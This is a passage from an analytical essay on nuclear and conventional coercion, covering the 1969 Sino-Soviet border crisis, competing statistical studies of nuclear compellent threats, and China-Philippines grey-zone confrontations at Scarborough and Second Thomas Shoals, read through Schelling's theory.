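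Downes and Glaser explain why Nixon's nuclear alert failed. Nixon wanted the Soviets to notice it without the American public finding out, so he kept it so small that it could look like a bluff. Nobody clearly told Moscow what the alert was about, so a Soviet official would have had to guess that bombers near the North Pole were related to negotiations over Vietnam. He might just as easily have connected them with China, because the Soviet Union was in a nuclear crisis with China that October.

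### The border clash of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao (Damansky to the Soviets), a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty soldiers. A larger clash followed on 15 March. Mao apparently meant only to discourage further Soviet provocations along the border, but the Soviet leaders were deeply shocked and feared a large-scale Chinese invasion. The Soviet military newspaper threatened China with nuclear missiles.

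China had nuclear weapons by then, but very few, and Soviet leaders believed they could destroy them all in a first strike. Yet the Soviet Union's vast nuclear superiority did not deter China from starting a small fight over a small island. Snyder's paradox does not really explain this, because China had no secure second strike. Mao seems simply to have thought that the fight would stay small.

The Soviets then turned from deterrence to compellence and demanded that China return to talks about the border. In June they moved bombers to the Far East and had the crews practise attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. China still refused to talk. In August Soviet diplomats began asking other governments, including the American one, how they would react to a Soviet strike on those sites. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, leaked these inquiries, and the news affected Mao deeply. According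 to Downes and Glaser, there is overwhelming evidence that Chinese leaders then feared an imminent nuclear attack. China dropped its condition that the Soviets first admit the old border treaties were unequal, and the talks began in October.

This may be the best example of a nuclear threat that forced another nuclear state to act. The August threat was more frightening than the June one partly because it seemed less staged. A government that privately asks others how they would react to an attack may well be planning one. Hearing about the inquiries from the CIA can only have made them more frightening.

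The Soviets, though, were asking only for talks, which China could join without giving up any territory. With *c* that low, even a modest chance of attack was enough to make China agree. Once the talks had started, China conceded nothing. Its fear of the Soviet Union also gave Mao a strong reason to mend relations with the United States, which Moscow badly wanted to avoid.

The threat that brought China to the talks also created a considerable risk of war. Most of the Chinese leadership left Beijing in October, and China put its armed forces on alert in case the Soviets used the talks as cover for an attack. If Soviet intelligence had mistaken these measures for preparations to strike, war might have followed.

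### What do the numbers show?

Historians can argue about any one of these crises, so political scientists have tried counting outcomes across many. In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Because some threats came from several countries at once, the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

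| Challenger | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

The gap in these figures probably doesn't mean that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann had allowed for conventional strength, the stakes, past conflicts and shows of force, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no advantage from nuclear weapons with any of five measures of nuclear strength. The result held when they broadened their definition of success to include threats that the challenger backed with a little force or that won only part of what it wanted.

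They also checked whether nuclear states behave as if they were better at brinkmanship. Challengers with nuclear weapons made some show of military force in 78 percent of cases, barely more than the 74 percent for challengers without them. In most crises, leaders with nuclear weapons never mentioned them.

Sechser and Fuhrmann think this is because nuclear weapons are poorly suited to forcing concessions. A state usually can't gain territory by destroying it. Using the weapons would also provoke a furious international reaction, and a state trying to gain something rarely has its survival at stake. Schelling would have agreed with most of this, which is why he thought threats had to leave something to chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that leaders hate giving up control, so they seldom make threats of that kind.

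Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who favours a larger American arsenal, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* (Kroenig 2018) looked only at crises between states that both had nuclear weapons. There were 20 between 1945 and 2001, according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine, and they produced 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals as states with the smaller one.

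His explanation is that the stronger state would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a higher risk of one. This fits the formula for *r*\*, the greatest risk a government will accept, but the explanation depends heavily on how much less the state would suffer. In the earlier example of missile defence, cutting the loss from 1,000 to 500 raised the limit from 2 percent to 4. If a larger arsenal cut the loss only to 950, the limit would rise only to 2.1 percent.

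In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that the smaller reduction is the realistic one. Once both sides can retaliate, they write, more warheads give a state only "the illusion of leverage". They also accuse Kroenig of contradicting himself, because he wants weapons aimed at the enemy's missiles but measures the result in civilian deaths. That criticism fails, because a state that destroys missiles on the ground saves the people those missiles would have killed. The serious question is whether it could destroy enough of them to matter.

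Kroenig's data have drawn heavier criticism. He took them from a general catalogue of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 percent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The catalogue lists this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, though neither had tried to coerce the other. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although Iraq ignored the threat and American troops had to fight.

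Kroenig's analysis also has a statistical problem. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a re-analysis of his data, notes that he entered every pair of countries twice, once from each side. If the United States wins a crisis, the Soviet Union has usually lost it, so the second entry adds very little information. Treating the two entries as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. In the re-analysis, having an assured second strike was consistently associated with winning, which is much closer to what Schelling would have expected.

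In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Sechser and Fuhrmann summarise Kroenig's main criticism as a complaint that their results were so puzzling that something must be wrong with the data. That is a weak argument, but a reader might share the unease, because it would be odd if a weapon that can destroy a country within hours made no difference to what that country was willing to concede.

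### Ten threats

Part of the answer is that neither study specifically tested nuclear threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether having nuclear weapons helped a state that made any kind of threat, and Kroenig tested whether having more of them helped a state in any kind of crisis. Downes and Glaser reviewed both sets of cases and found a demand backed by a nuclear threat in 12 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases and 17 percent of Kroenig's.

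By their count, states have made only ten such threats since 1945.

| Date | Threat | Demand | Did the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
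| 1962 | United States to the Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Return to border talks | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Return to border talks | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States to the Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States to Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No |
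| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists | No |

Three successes in ten is a success rate of 30 percent, but that figure depends on how disputed cases are counted. Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria, all within a few days, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the invasion mattered more. Kennedy also made concessions in the Cuban missile crisis. If only one of the three successes is counted, the rate falls to 10 percent.

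The larger studies have this problem too, though to a lesser degree. Sechser and Fuhrmann's ten successes include two for Suez, because Britain and France withdrew after the Soviet Union threatened them with rockets. Downes and Glaser call that threat a bluff and, like most historians, credit American economic pressure. The verdicts are reversed for the border talks of 1969. *Standoffs* lists the Soviet demand as a failure because there was some fighting before China complied, while Downes and Glaser count the August threat as a success.

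Unsurprisingly, the statistical studies contradict each other, as Logan (2022) observes in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) suggest that researchers have been wrong to look for one answer, because there are different kinds of crises and a study's result depends on which kind it includes. Preble and Ruiz go further and object to treating such singular events as interchangeable data at all. Their objection is reasonable for a sample of ten. But researchers who refuse to compare crises are left with accounts like Dulles's, and it took both comparison and archives to reveal the errors in those.

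### Why the cases select themselves

Governments choose which crises to enter, and this distorts all of these counts. Suppose a nuclear-armed state wants something in 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the other side cares little and gives way before anyone makes an open threat. In the other 40, the other side cares a great deal and gives in to only eight threats. A researcher who counted threats would find a success rate of 20 percent, even though the state got its way in 68 disputes.

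These numbers are invented, but real crises pose the same problem. By the time one government openly threatens another with nuclear weapons, the governments that are easily frightened have already backed down. The rest knew about the other side's arsenal when they chose not to, so its size may no longer help predict who will give in. In Sechser's bargaining model, powerful states also tend to demand more, and their threats may fail more often as a result.

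Sechser and Fuhrmann examined whether nuclear states were failing because they picked the hardest fights. If so, their demands should have concerned territory or who governs a country more often than other states' demands did. But 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned these issues, compared with 72 percent of other states'. Many of the failed demands required little of the target, such as the demand that North Korea release the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship it had seized in 1968. A statistical model that estimated both when states make threats and when the threats succeed gave the same result as before.

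These checks make it unlikely that selection hides a large nuclear advantage, though they cannot rule it out. Whether a dispute is over territory only roughly indicates how much a government cares about it. China, for example, cared little about Zhenbao island itself but a great deal about its treaties with Russia.

Downes and Glaser think selection explains why nuclear threats sometimes work and sometimes don't. If both sides saw the danger coming and stayed in the crisis anyway, the outcome depends on how they then show how much they care about the dispute. In Berlin, Khrushchev set deadlines and then extended or dropped them, and the West concluded that he would not carry out his threats. In 1969 the Soviets went from practice bombing runs to what looked like preparations for an attack, and China gave way.

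A large nuclear advantage ought to help, however, when the nuclear threat comes as a surprise, because the target has not taken it into account beforehand. Until the attack on Hiroshima, Japan's leaders did not know that an atomic bomb existed, let alone that the United States had one. Khrushchev thought he could get his missiles into Cuba before anyone noticed. The journal version of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) keeps this distinction between surprise and expected threats. The distinction is sensible, but there are only four surprise threats and six expected ones to test it on, so it is closer to an informed reading of history than to a finding.

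They also considered whether nuclear weapons win concessions before anyone makes a threat, and they doubt this happens often. A nuclear threat would be believable only if something important were at stake, and historians would notice if a government gave that up for no visible reason. A government that expected such a threat would also do better to wait and see whether it came.

### Why deterrence leaves so little evidence

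That argument works for compellence, because a concession is an event, but not for deterrence, which succeeds when nothing happens. If a government thinks about attacking and decides against it, there may be no crisis, troop movement or document. If the threat is old and familiar, as Schelling said of Berlin, the government may never think about attacking at all.

Failures, on the other hand, are easy to find. Researchers who study crises mostly see cases where deterrence had already failed to prevent a challenge, and where the challengers were the hardest to frighten. A strong promise to defend an ally may scare off every cautious opponent and leave only the determined ones, who go on to fight. That promise will then look worse than a weak one in the records of crises.

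Supporters and critics of nuclear deterrence largely agree that no one knows exactly how well it works. Panda (2026), in *Logics of Arming*, describes the mainstream American view that nuclear weapons deter to a degree that is "unknowable with precision, but nonzero". Preble and Ruiz call deterrence an unproven theory and regard confident lists of the wars it has prevented as speculation. Still, they think that eighty years without a war between great powers suggests a connection worth taking seriously. It does, but alliances, trade and the memory of two world wars may also help explain the peace.

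Researchers can avoid this difficulty by studying how often crises happen instead of who wins them. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* does this with new data on nuclear forces, and finds that a nuclear-armed state is no less likely to start a crisis with a nuclear-armed opponent when that opponent has the larger arsenal. This counts against the view that nuclear superiority deters rivals from starting crises, and Zhenbao is a good illustration. It is not evidence against the value of having a secure arsenal.

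Brookings' *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice*, from September 2026, examines whether different American nuclear strategies have coincided with few crises or many. This is more useful to a president than a tally of wins, since avoiding a crisis is usually better than winning one. But governments do not choose their strategies at random. Eisenhower relied heavily on nuclear threats while China was shelling Quemoy and Khrushchev was issuing ultimatums over Berlin. A simple count would link his strategy with many crises without showing whether it provoked them, failed to prevent them or kept them from being worse.

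## Does the theory explain the contest over reefs in the South China Sea?

China and the Philippines have struggled over reefs in the South China Sea for three decades, mostly without ultimatums or gunfire. Their coast guards block, spray and sometimes ram each other's boats. Analysts call this pressure short of armed attack "grey-zone action". It is still bargaining of the kind Schelling described, because each side wants the reef, neither wants a war over it, and each hopes the other will back down.

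China took control of access to Scarborough Shoal in 2012, but it has not dislodged the few Philippine marines stationed at Second Thomas Shoal. Scarborough is a triangle of coral around a lagoon, about 124 nautical miles off the Philippine coast, and neither China nor the Philippines had a garrison there at the time. Second Thomas is farther south, in the Spratlys, and the marines there live on a rusting ship.

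### How Manila lost Scarborough Shoal

On 8 April 2012 a Philippine navy plane spotted eight Chinese fishing boats in the Scarborough lagoon. Manila sent its largest warship, and two days later its sailors boarded the boats to arrest the crews for illegal fishing. A fisherman called for help by satellite phone. *Cooperative Deterrence/Compellence?* (Wang, 2012) reports that two ships from a Chinese civilian agency then moved between the warship and the fishing boats.

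This left Manila with the last chance to avoid a clash. The warship could reach the fishermen only by ramming or firing on civilian ships, and the Philippines would then have started the fight. On 12 April the warship left and a Philippine coast guard boat took its place. The fishing boats went home the next day, but the stand-off continued for almost two months. China sent its most advanced fisheries patrol ship. Wang, a scholar at Peking University, says the Chinese civilian ships reportedly stayed within range of their own navy's missiles.

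Public anger made it harder for Beijing to back down. In a Chinese newspaper's survey of seven cities that April, 78.5 percent of respondents supported military counterattacks against provocations in the South China Sea, and only about 7 percent wanted to avoid fierce confrontation. Schelling treated this kind of pressure as a source of commitment, though a government that censors its press can influence how angry the public gets.

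On 5 June the two governments agreed to withdraw their official ships from the lagoon. The Philippine ships left the area later that month, and Chinese ships have controlled access to the shoal ever since. Manila accuses Beijing of breaking a promise to leave, which Beijing denies making.

Whoever is right, the episode damaged assurance. Manila pulled back and lost the shoal anyway, so it has reason to think that giving way again would hurt it as much as refusing. In the inequality given earlier, *q* has risen towards *p*, so a coercer has to threaten much more harm to get the same result.

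Wang used Schelling's vocabulary to defend the Chinese side. He argued that the other claimants had abandoned an understanding to shelve the disputes and develop the sea jointly, and that China should therefore deter them from changing the status quo and compel them to cooperate again. The Philippine government thought it was enforcing its own fishing laws against intruders, and each government believed it was deterring the other.

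### Buoys, a raft and a great many patrols

Since 2012 China has used salami tactics to tighten its hold on Scarborough. It declared a nature reserve there in September 2025 and installed two buoys the following month. In May 2026 the Philippines found a floating platform, six metres square, in the lagoon and protested. Chinese officials called it a temporary research facility, and it was gone by 17 June.

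The patrols have grown much faster than the collection of floating objects. In *Occupational Risk?*, Sato (2026) used ships' tracking signals to count ship-days (one ship present for one day) at the shoal. The Chinese coast guard logged 516 in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is about 156 a month, compared with 43 for Philippine government ships. The Chinese coast guard ships patrol a ring about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, and six to eight nominally civilian militia boats stay closer in.

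No single patrol or buoy is worth a war, but together they have given China something close to possession of the shoal. China has not dredged it or put up a permanent building, which Sato calls the traditional red lines. The removal of the platform may mean that China still respects those lines, or only that the researchers had finished.

China has been less restrained in the Paracels, which it holds and Vietnam claims, than at Scarborough. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) cites an estimate that dredgers have created about 1,490 acres of land at Antelope Reef. This is China's first major island-building since 2017, and the new island is almost as big as the one at Mischief Reef in the Spratlys. The reason for the difference may be that there was no rival garrison to obstruct the work, that Vietnam has no defence treaty with the United States, or that the Paracels are closer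 to China.

On 20 June 2026, a Philippine frigate on patrol encountered four Chinese warships near Scarborough Shoal, Zheng (2026) reports in *China and Philippines in a rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal*, citing Philippine television. Each side told the other by radio to leave at once, and the frigate launched its helicopter. The Philippines, the United States and three other countries finished a long joint exercise the same day. Beijing had not commented on the encounter by 23 June.

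On 23 July a Chinese coast guard ship turned a water cannon on a Philippine fisheries vessel at Scarborough Shoal. Manila said the vessel was on a humanitarian mission and that the jet hit it indirectly. Beijing said it had driven away two ships that had ignored warnings, according to The Straits Times' *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026). The governments traded blame over more clashes the next day, while China held military drills near its island province of Hainan.

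### The ship on Second Thomas Shoal

In 1995 China seized Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. Four years later the Philippine navy ran an old landing ship, the BRP *Sierra Madre*, aground on nearby Second Thomas Shoal and left marines on board. The ship still belongs to the navy, so an attack on it would be an attack on a Philippine warship.

The *Sierra Madre* is a tripwire. Its marines could not hold off the Chinese navy, but China could remove them only by attacking them. The wreck also resembles the burned bridge in Schelling's example, because it will never sail again, so Manila cannot quietly withdraw it.

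The men on the *Sierra Madre*, like the Berlin garrison, are vulnerable because they depend on outside supplies. China can stop the supply boats without touching the ship. The US Navy escorted the boats that supplied Quemoy in 1958, but the Philippines has run its own missions to Second Thomas Shoal, and in 2024 it turned down American offers of help. China can therefore block a boat without confronting an American crew, and American involvement depends on a treaty.

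### What would bring in the United States?

Under the 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty, the United States and the Philippines each promise to act against an armed attack on the other in the Pacific, following their own constitutional procedures. Neither is automatically obliged to go to war. The treaty covers attacks on either country's home territory, on Pacific islands under its jurisdiction, and on its armed forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific. Washington has since said that this includes attacks on the Philippine coast guard anywhere in the South China Sea.

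The treaty protects ships and crews better than reefs. Because the United States takes no position on who owns the reefs, China could occupy Mischief Reef and close off Scarborough without attacking anything the treaty clearly covered. The treaty also doesn't define "armed attack", so it is open to dispute whether the term covers the use of a water cannon.

The Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, tried to draw a clearer line at a security conference in Singapore in May 2024. He said that a wilful act that killed a Filipino would come very close to an act of war and would almost certainly cross a red line.

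China came close to it within three weeks. On 17 June, Chinese coast guard crews with knives and axes stopped Philippine navy boats on a supply run to the *Sierra Madre*. They boarded and damaged the boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. China said that the boats had intruded and that its officers had behaved professionally. A senior Philippine official said the clash was probably a misunderstanding or an accident, but the defence secretary then called it a deliberate use of force. Marcos eventually called it deliberate but not an armed attack, and he did not invoke the treaty. In July the two governments reached a provisional arrangement for supply missions.

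A death is a clear threshold because nobody can dispute whether a man is dead. But China can infer from it that injuring people and wrecking boats would not cross the threshold. The word "wilful" also allows Manila to decline to act on its threat, because a drowning after a collision may look like an accident. That flexibility could prevent a war, but it also weakens the threat.

The arrangement did not end the violence. On 20 July 2026, sailors from the two sides fought near the *Sierra Madre*. *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash* (Dang, 2026) reports China's account, in which two Philippine dinghies rammed a Chinese patrol boat head-on and their crews attacked the officers with oars and long sticks. Manila accused the Chinese of hitting a Philippine navy sailor on the head with a wooden baton, and a slightly harder blow could have tested Marcos's red line.

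### Ramming and the risk that somebody dies

On 18 September 2026, a Chinese coast guard ship and a Philippine fisheries vessel collided near Sabina Shoal, off the Philippine island of Palawan. The Philippine vessel was delivering fuel to fishermen. The collision bent the Philippine vessel's railings but hurt nobody, according to AsiaOne's *China vessel rams and damages Philippine boat on refuelling mission* (2026). Manila said the Chinese ship had rammed the vessel deliberately. Beijing said the Philippine vessel had suddenly sped up and cut across the Chinese ship's bow.

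The dispute resembles Schelling's example of the motorists. Both governments were arguing about who had the last chance to avoid the crash, and a captain who wants the other ship to turn away has every reason to leave that chance to the other captain. Brinkmanship at sea works as it does on Schelling's slope, except that a single slip usually causes only minor damage.

Su Mon and Buenaventura (2026), in *As South China Sea confrontations ramp up*, count incidents across the whole sea from January 2025 to late May 2026.

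| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Deliberate collisions that caused damage | 3 |
| Confrontations, such as water cannon, boarding or seizure of equipment | 16 |
| Harassment, such as chasing, blocking or near collisions | 56 |
| Movements of forces, including land reclamation | 134 |
| Military exercises | 176 |

Most of the activity is display, and the dangerous kinds are the rarest, but small risks add up. Sato found that Chinese and Philippine government ships interacted near Scarborough on 112 days in the first half of 2026, or about three days in five. If each such day carried a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody dies, 224 such days a year would bring the yearly chance of at least one death to about 20 percent. If a death had a 5 percent chance of leading to a war between China and the United States, the yearly risk of war would be about 1 percent.

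These probabilities are invented, and the real ones may be much lower. Still, each time a captain turns his water cannon on a boat, he adds a little to the danger, and the total may be large if two governments keep this up for a decade. Su Mon and Buenaventura think a single unintended death could create a serious risk of conflict. They recall that the Philippine-American war of 1899 began when an American soldier shot a Filipino who was walking towards a bridge.

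The latest clash suggests that the area of risk is growing. On 28 November 2026 a Philippine aircraft challenged a Chinese research ship off the northern Philippine coast. On 5 December the Chinese coast guard fired water cannon at one of the largest Philippine patrol ships as it challenged another research vessel. Inquisitr's *Philippines protests after China fires water cannon at BRP Teresa Magbanua* (2026) places the clash more than 100 nautical miles off northern Luzon, closer to the main Philippine islands than earlier clashes over reefs.

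Manila called the research illegal, and Washington condemned China's actions. Beijing's account, in China Military's *China Coast Guard takes steps after Philippine vessel disrupts marine survey operations* (2026), places the survey east of the Dongsha Islands, which China claims and Taiwan holds. In that account, the Philippine ship approached despite repeated warnings and endangered the work. Manila and Beijing could be describing the same waters, but each presents the other as the intruder.

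### Why coast guards and not navies?

Schelling argued that enemies can limit a fight without negotiating if they can find a simple boundary that both notice. "No gas" worked in the Second World War, but a rule allowing a little gas would have led to arguments over how much. In the South China Sea, hull colour marks the boundary. White coast guard ships may push other vessels and spray them with water cannon, while grey warships mostly keep their distance.

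In 2012, Manila learned the value of keeping its navy out of reef disputes when it sent a warship to arrest fishermen and then had to replace it with a coast guard boat. APARC's *Beijing Can Take the South China Sea Without Firing a Shot* argues that China deliberately uses coast guard and civilian vessels because sending its navy would signal an escalation it does not yet want. Su Mon and Buenaventura also think that Beijing will not go beyond grey-zone tactics, at least for now.

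The limit is less firm than "no gas". The naval stand-off in June 2026 came close to breaking it. AsiaOne's *China's military, coast guard, patrol contested shoal in South China Sea* (2026) reports that both China's military and its coast guard patrolled around Scarborough on 30 July. A coast guard ship can also sink a small boat quite easily, so the type of ship limits the weapons the two sides use more than the harm they can do.

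China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) aim to finish a code of conduct for the South China Sea by the end of 2026. Negotiators have reportedly agreed on about 70 percent of the draft. The unresolved issues include where the code applies, whether it is binding and what outside powers may do. China wants to ban joint exercises with outside powers, which would weaken the Philippines' main means of deterrence. A written code might help the two sides avoid misunderstandings, but it will not settle who has to leave a reef.

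### Taking instead of threatening

The political scientist Dan Altman doubts that crises depend mainly on whose threats are more believable. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) collects every case since 1918 in which one state seized a small piece of another's territory as a fait accompli. Altman found that states gain territory this way far more often than by threatening another government into handing it over. Two-thirds of these land grabs targeted grey areas, meaning poorly defined borders or islands awkwardly placed between two countries.

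His later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. They now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. Some misjudge what the other side will accept, and many wars since 1945 began this way.

Schelling's theory is mainly about making an opponent believe something. Altman's challenger looks for a gap in the opponent's red line and exploits it, and may not need to be believed at all. NSI (2018), in slides on the fait accompli, adds that although a state does not need credibility to take land, credibility is useful for keeping it.

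The two shoals fit Altman's argument well. China gained Mischief Reef and Scarborough without first persuading Manila to give them up. Ownership of both was disputed, and neither had a Philippine garrison. China has not stormed Second Thomas Shoal, where it would have to attack marines on a Philippine navy ship. Schelling's theory explains why an opponent would hesitate to attack the marines, but Altman's better predicts which reefs China would take.

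Altman is closer to Schelling than this suggests. Schelling described salami tactics and saw the advantage of getting into position first. He paid much less attention to how often such moves succeed without testing either side's willingness to risk war. Schelling's ideas are more useful after a seizure, when the state that lost the reef must decide whether to retake it and the new holder must persuade it not to.

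Second Thomas Shoal also bears on the dispute over tripwires. Reiter and Poast argued that troops deter when they can affect the fighting. The marines on the *Sierra Madre* cannot, yet they have held the shoal for 27 years. This supports Schelling, though China may never have planned to storm the ship and may expect the hull to rust away before it has to decide whether to do so.

Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material value of disputed land cannot explain most seizures since 1945. States often take territory "to be seen seizing it", and officers' career ambitions are often the cause. Schelling's simpler models leave out these ambitions because they treat a government as one player.

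The 2012 stand-off at Scarborough Shoal does not fit this explanation well. In Wang's account, the ships there reported through their agencies to the foreign ministry, and the top leadership approved sending them, so the decision seems to have come from the centre. However, Wang set out to show that China's agencies had coordinated better than outsiders expected, and he admits that they often fail to coordinate.

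### Why does China coerce some neighbours and not others?

Altman explains how states gain territory. Ketian Zhang's *Cautious Bully* (2019) examines when China puts pressure on a neighbour and how it chooses its methods. Zhang studied China's disputes in the South China Sea from 1990 to 2015 and found a pattern that power alone does not explain. China used military coercion in the 1990s, when it was weak, refrained from coercion between 2000 and 2006, and from 2007 used mostly non-military methods even though its navy was growing quickly.

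In Zhang's explanation, China punishes one neighbour partly to gain a reputation for resolve that will deter the others. China weighs this benefit against the economic cost, which depends on how much it needs the neighbour as a market or supplier. It also considers the risk of geopolitical backlash, in which the neighbour or other states band together against it.

| China's situation | What Zhang expects |
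|---|---|
| Great need to look resolved, low economic cost | Coercion is more likely |
| Great need to look resolved, high economic cost | Coercion only over the most important issues |
| Coercion worthwhile, high risk of backlash | Sanctions or grey-zone action instead of military force |

After the Philippines tried to arrest the fishermen in 2012, China blocked imports of Philippine bananas. China needed the bananas much less than the growers needed the Chinese market. Zhang also thinks grey-zone action helps a state control escalation, because the state can deny having used military force and make it harder for an ally to invoke a defence treaty.

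Schelling would have agreed that a state may punish one opponent to impress another. But he said little about why a strong state would hold back for six years, or why it would restrict banana imports rather than use military force. Zhang's theory predicts both from China's circumstances, which makes it easier to test than a general claim about resolve.

Her data end in 2015. She called China's coercion infrequent, which is hard to reconcile with events at Scarborough Shoal in 2026, but her view that China prefers civilian tools has held up well. The Philippines has already signed agreements that let French, Japanese, Canadian and New Zealand troops operate on its soil, and in May 2026 American forces test-fired a Tomahawk cruise missile there. If much of the backlash against China's coercion has already happened, her view implies that fear of causing it may restrain China less than it used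 to.

Zhang's distinction between coercion and brute force is also hard to apply at sea. She says that seizing land is not coercion, because it does not require the victim to do anything, but she lists the seizure of Mischief Reef among China's coercive acts. The confusion is understandable, because a ring of patrol ships around Scarborough Shoal both takes possession of it and is meant to make Philippine captains turn round.

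### Island-building as a strategic move

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models an idea from Schelling. A state makes a "strategic move" when it commits itself to a gain and leaves its opponent to choose between conceding and risking a fight. The paper gives China's island-building as an example.

In this model, two states each hold part of a disputed territory, and each decides whether to claim more. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and the winner of a fight takes the whole territory. If both do, they fight immediately. Each state knows how much harm it would suffer from making a claim, such as foreign condemnation, but not how much the other would suffer.

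Suppose that the defender holds half the territory, that every part of it is equally valuable, and that the defender has a 40 percent chance of winning a fight. If its losses from fighting would equal 10 percent of the territory's value, fighting is worth 40 − 10, or 30 percent. The defender will therefore concede any claim that leaves it at least 30 percent, so the challenger can take 20 percent. If the losses rise to 25 percent, fighting is worth only 15 percent, and the challenger can take 35 percent.

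The prospect of a worse war can therefore lead each side to demand more, because it expects the other to concede more to avoid fighting. Moving first can also lead a side to demand more. If a challenger has dug in and cut the defender's chance of winning from 40 percent to 30, it can take 30 percent of the territory even when the losses from fighting would equal only 10 percent of the territory's value.

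The model also separates two situations that call for opposite policies. When a conflict would be very damaging, states behave as in the game of chicken. Each is bolder if it thinks the other will back down, so looking tough helps keep the peace. When a conflict would do little damage and moving first is a large advantage, each side grabs territory because it fears the other will, and looking tough makes matters worse. Schelling described both problems but did not work out which conditions lead to each.

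The theory is hard to apply to the South China Sea because a war there would be ruinous, but a collision between patrol boats would do little damage. China and the Philippines have both increased their patrols at Scarborough Shoal, and each side's fear appears to be increasing the other's. Yet the Philippines has stood firm at Second Thomas Shoal without provoking a Chinese assault. The same show of resolve might deter China from attacking the Philippine wreck there and also encourage it to send more ships to the next reef.

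Baliga and Sjöström also found that making one's own territory more valuable can be a mistake. In their model, the owner could lose all of the territory in a war, so raising its value makes the owner readier to give up a part to avoid one, and its rivals demand more. A reader of Schelling might instead expect an expensive airfield to commit its owner to stay and fight. The result probably matters little for China's bases, since the Philippines and Vietnam have no realistic hope of capturing them. It may matter more in a war with the United States, which could destroy them.

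The model fits island-building better than the daily confrontations around islands. In the model, a state cannot withdraw a claim once made, but China removed its platform from the lagoon after three weeks. Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, allows for change over time and concludes that a rising state need not wait until it is as strong as its rival, and that any shift in power can lead it to seize territory if the losses from doing so are small enough. That fits China's capture of Mischief Reef in 1995, when its navy was still far weaker than America's.

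### Where do nuclear weapons come in?

Nuclear weapons play a small, indirect part in these disputes. A collision at Scarborough could lead to nuclear war only if somebody died, the United States then fought China, and that war escalated. Using the invented figures from earlier, the yearly risk of a war between the two countries is about 1 percent. If that war had a 2 percent chance of turning nuclear, the yearly risk of nuclear war would be about one in 5,000.

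With nuclear war set at a loss of 1,000, as before, the expected loss is only 0.2. A government that valued control of a reef at more than that would keep pushing. The same government would stop well short of sinking a Philippine warship if that carried, say, a 30 percent chance of war with the United States, because the expected nuclear loss alone would be 6. This fits Snyder's paradox fairly well, since the danger of nuclear war still leaves plenty of room for low-level confrontation.

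China's treatment of Vietnam suggests that nuclear weapons are not the main reason for its restraint. In 2014 Chinese law enforcement ships rammed Vietnamese vessels in a dispute over an oil rig. No nuclear power had promised to defend Vietnam, yet China used much the same methods as it uses against the Philippines. China also had good reasons to avoid a conventional war, including trade and the backlash that Zhang describes.

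Another reason, according to Su Mon and Buenaventura, is that Beijing cares far more about Taiwan. They doubt it would let a dispute over mostly uninhabited islets draw it into a war with the United States and spoil its plans for an island of more than 20 million people. Most of its military drills still focus on Taiwan. If Su Mon and Buenaventura are right, the reefs are more likely to become a battlefield in a war over Taiwan than to cause a major war.

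## What would deter a war over Taiwan, and what could make it nuclear?

China would gain far more by taking Taiwan than by taking a reef, but it would also risk far more, because the island has its own armed forces and an invasion could bring China into a direct war with the United States. To deter an attack, Washington and Taipei have to persuade Beijing that attacking would be ruinous and that it could accept the consequences of not attacking.

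### What have the two governments promised?

China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 requires the state to use "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major events occur that would lead to it, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out completely. In Schelling's terms, the law is a commitment, much like the resolution on Formosa that the US Congress passed in 1955. If Taiwan declared independence and a Chinese leader did nothing, he would be publicly failing to carry out his country's law.

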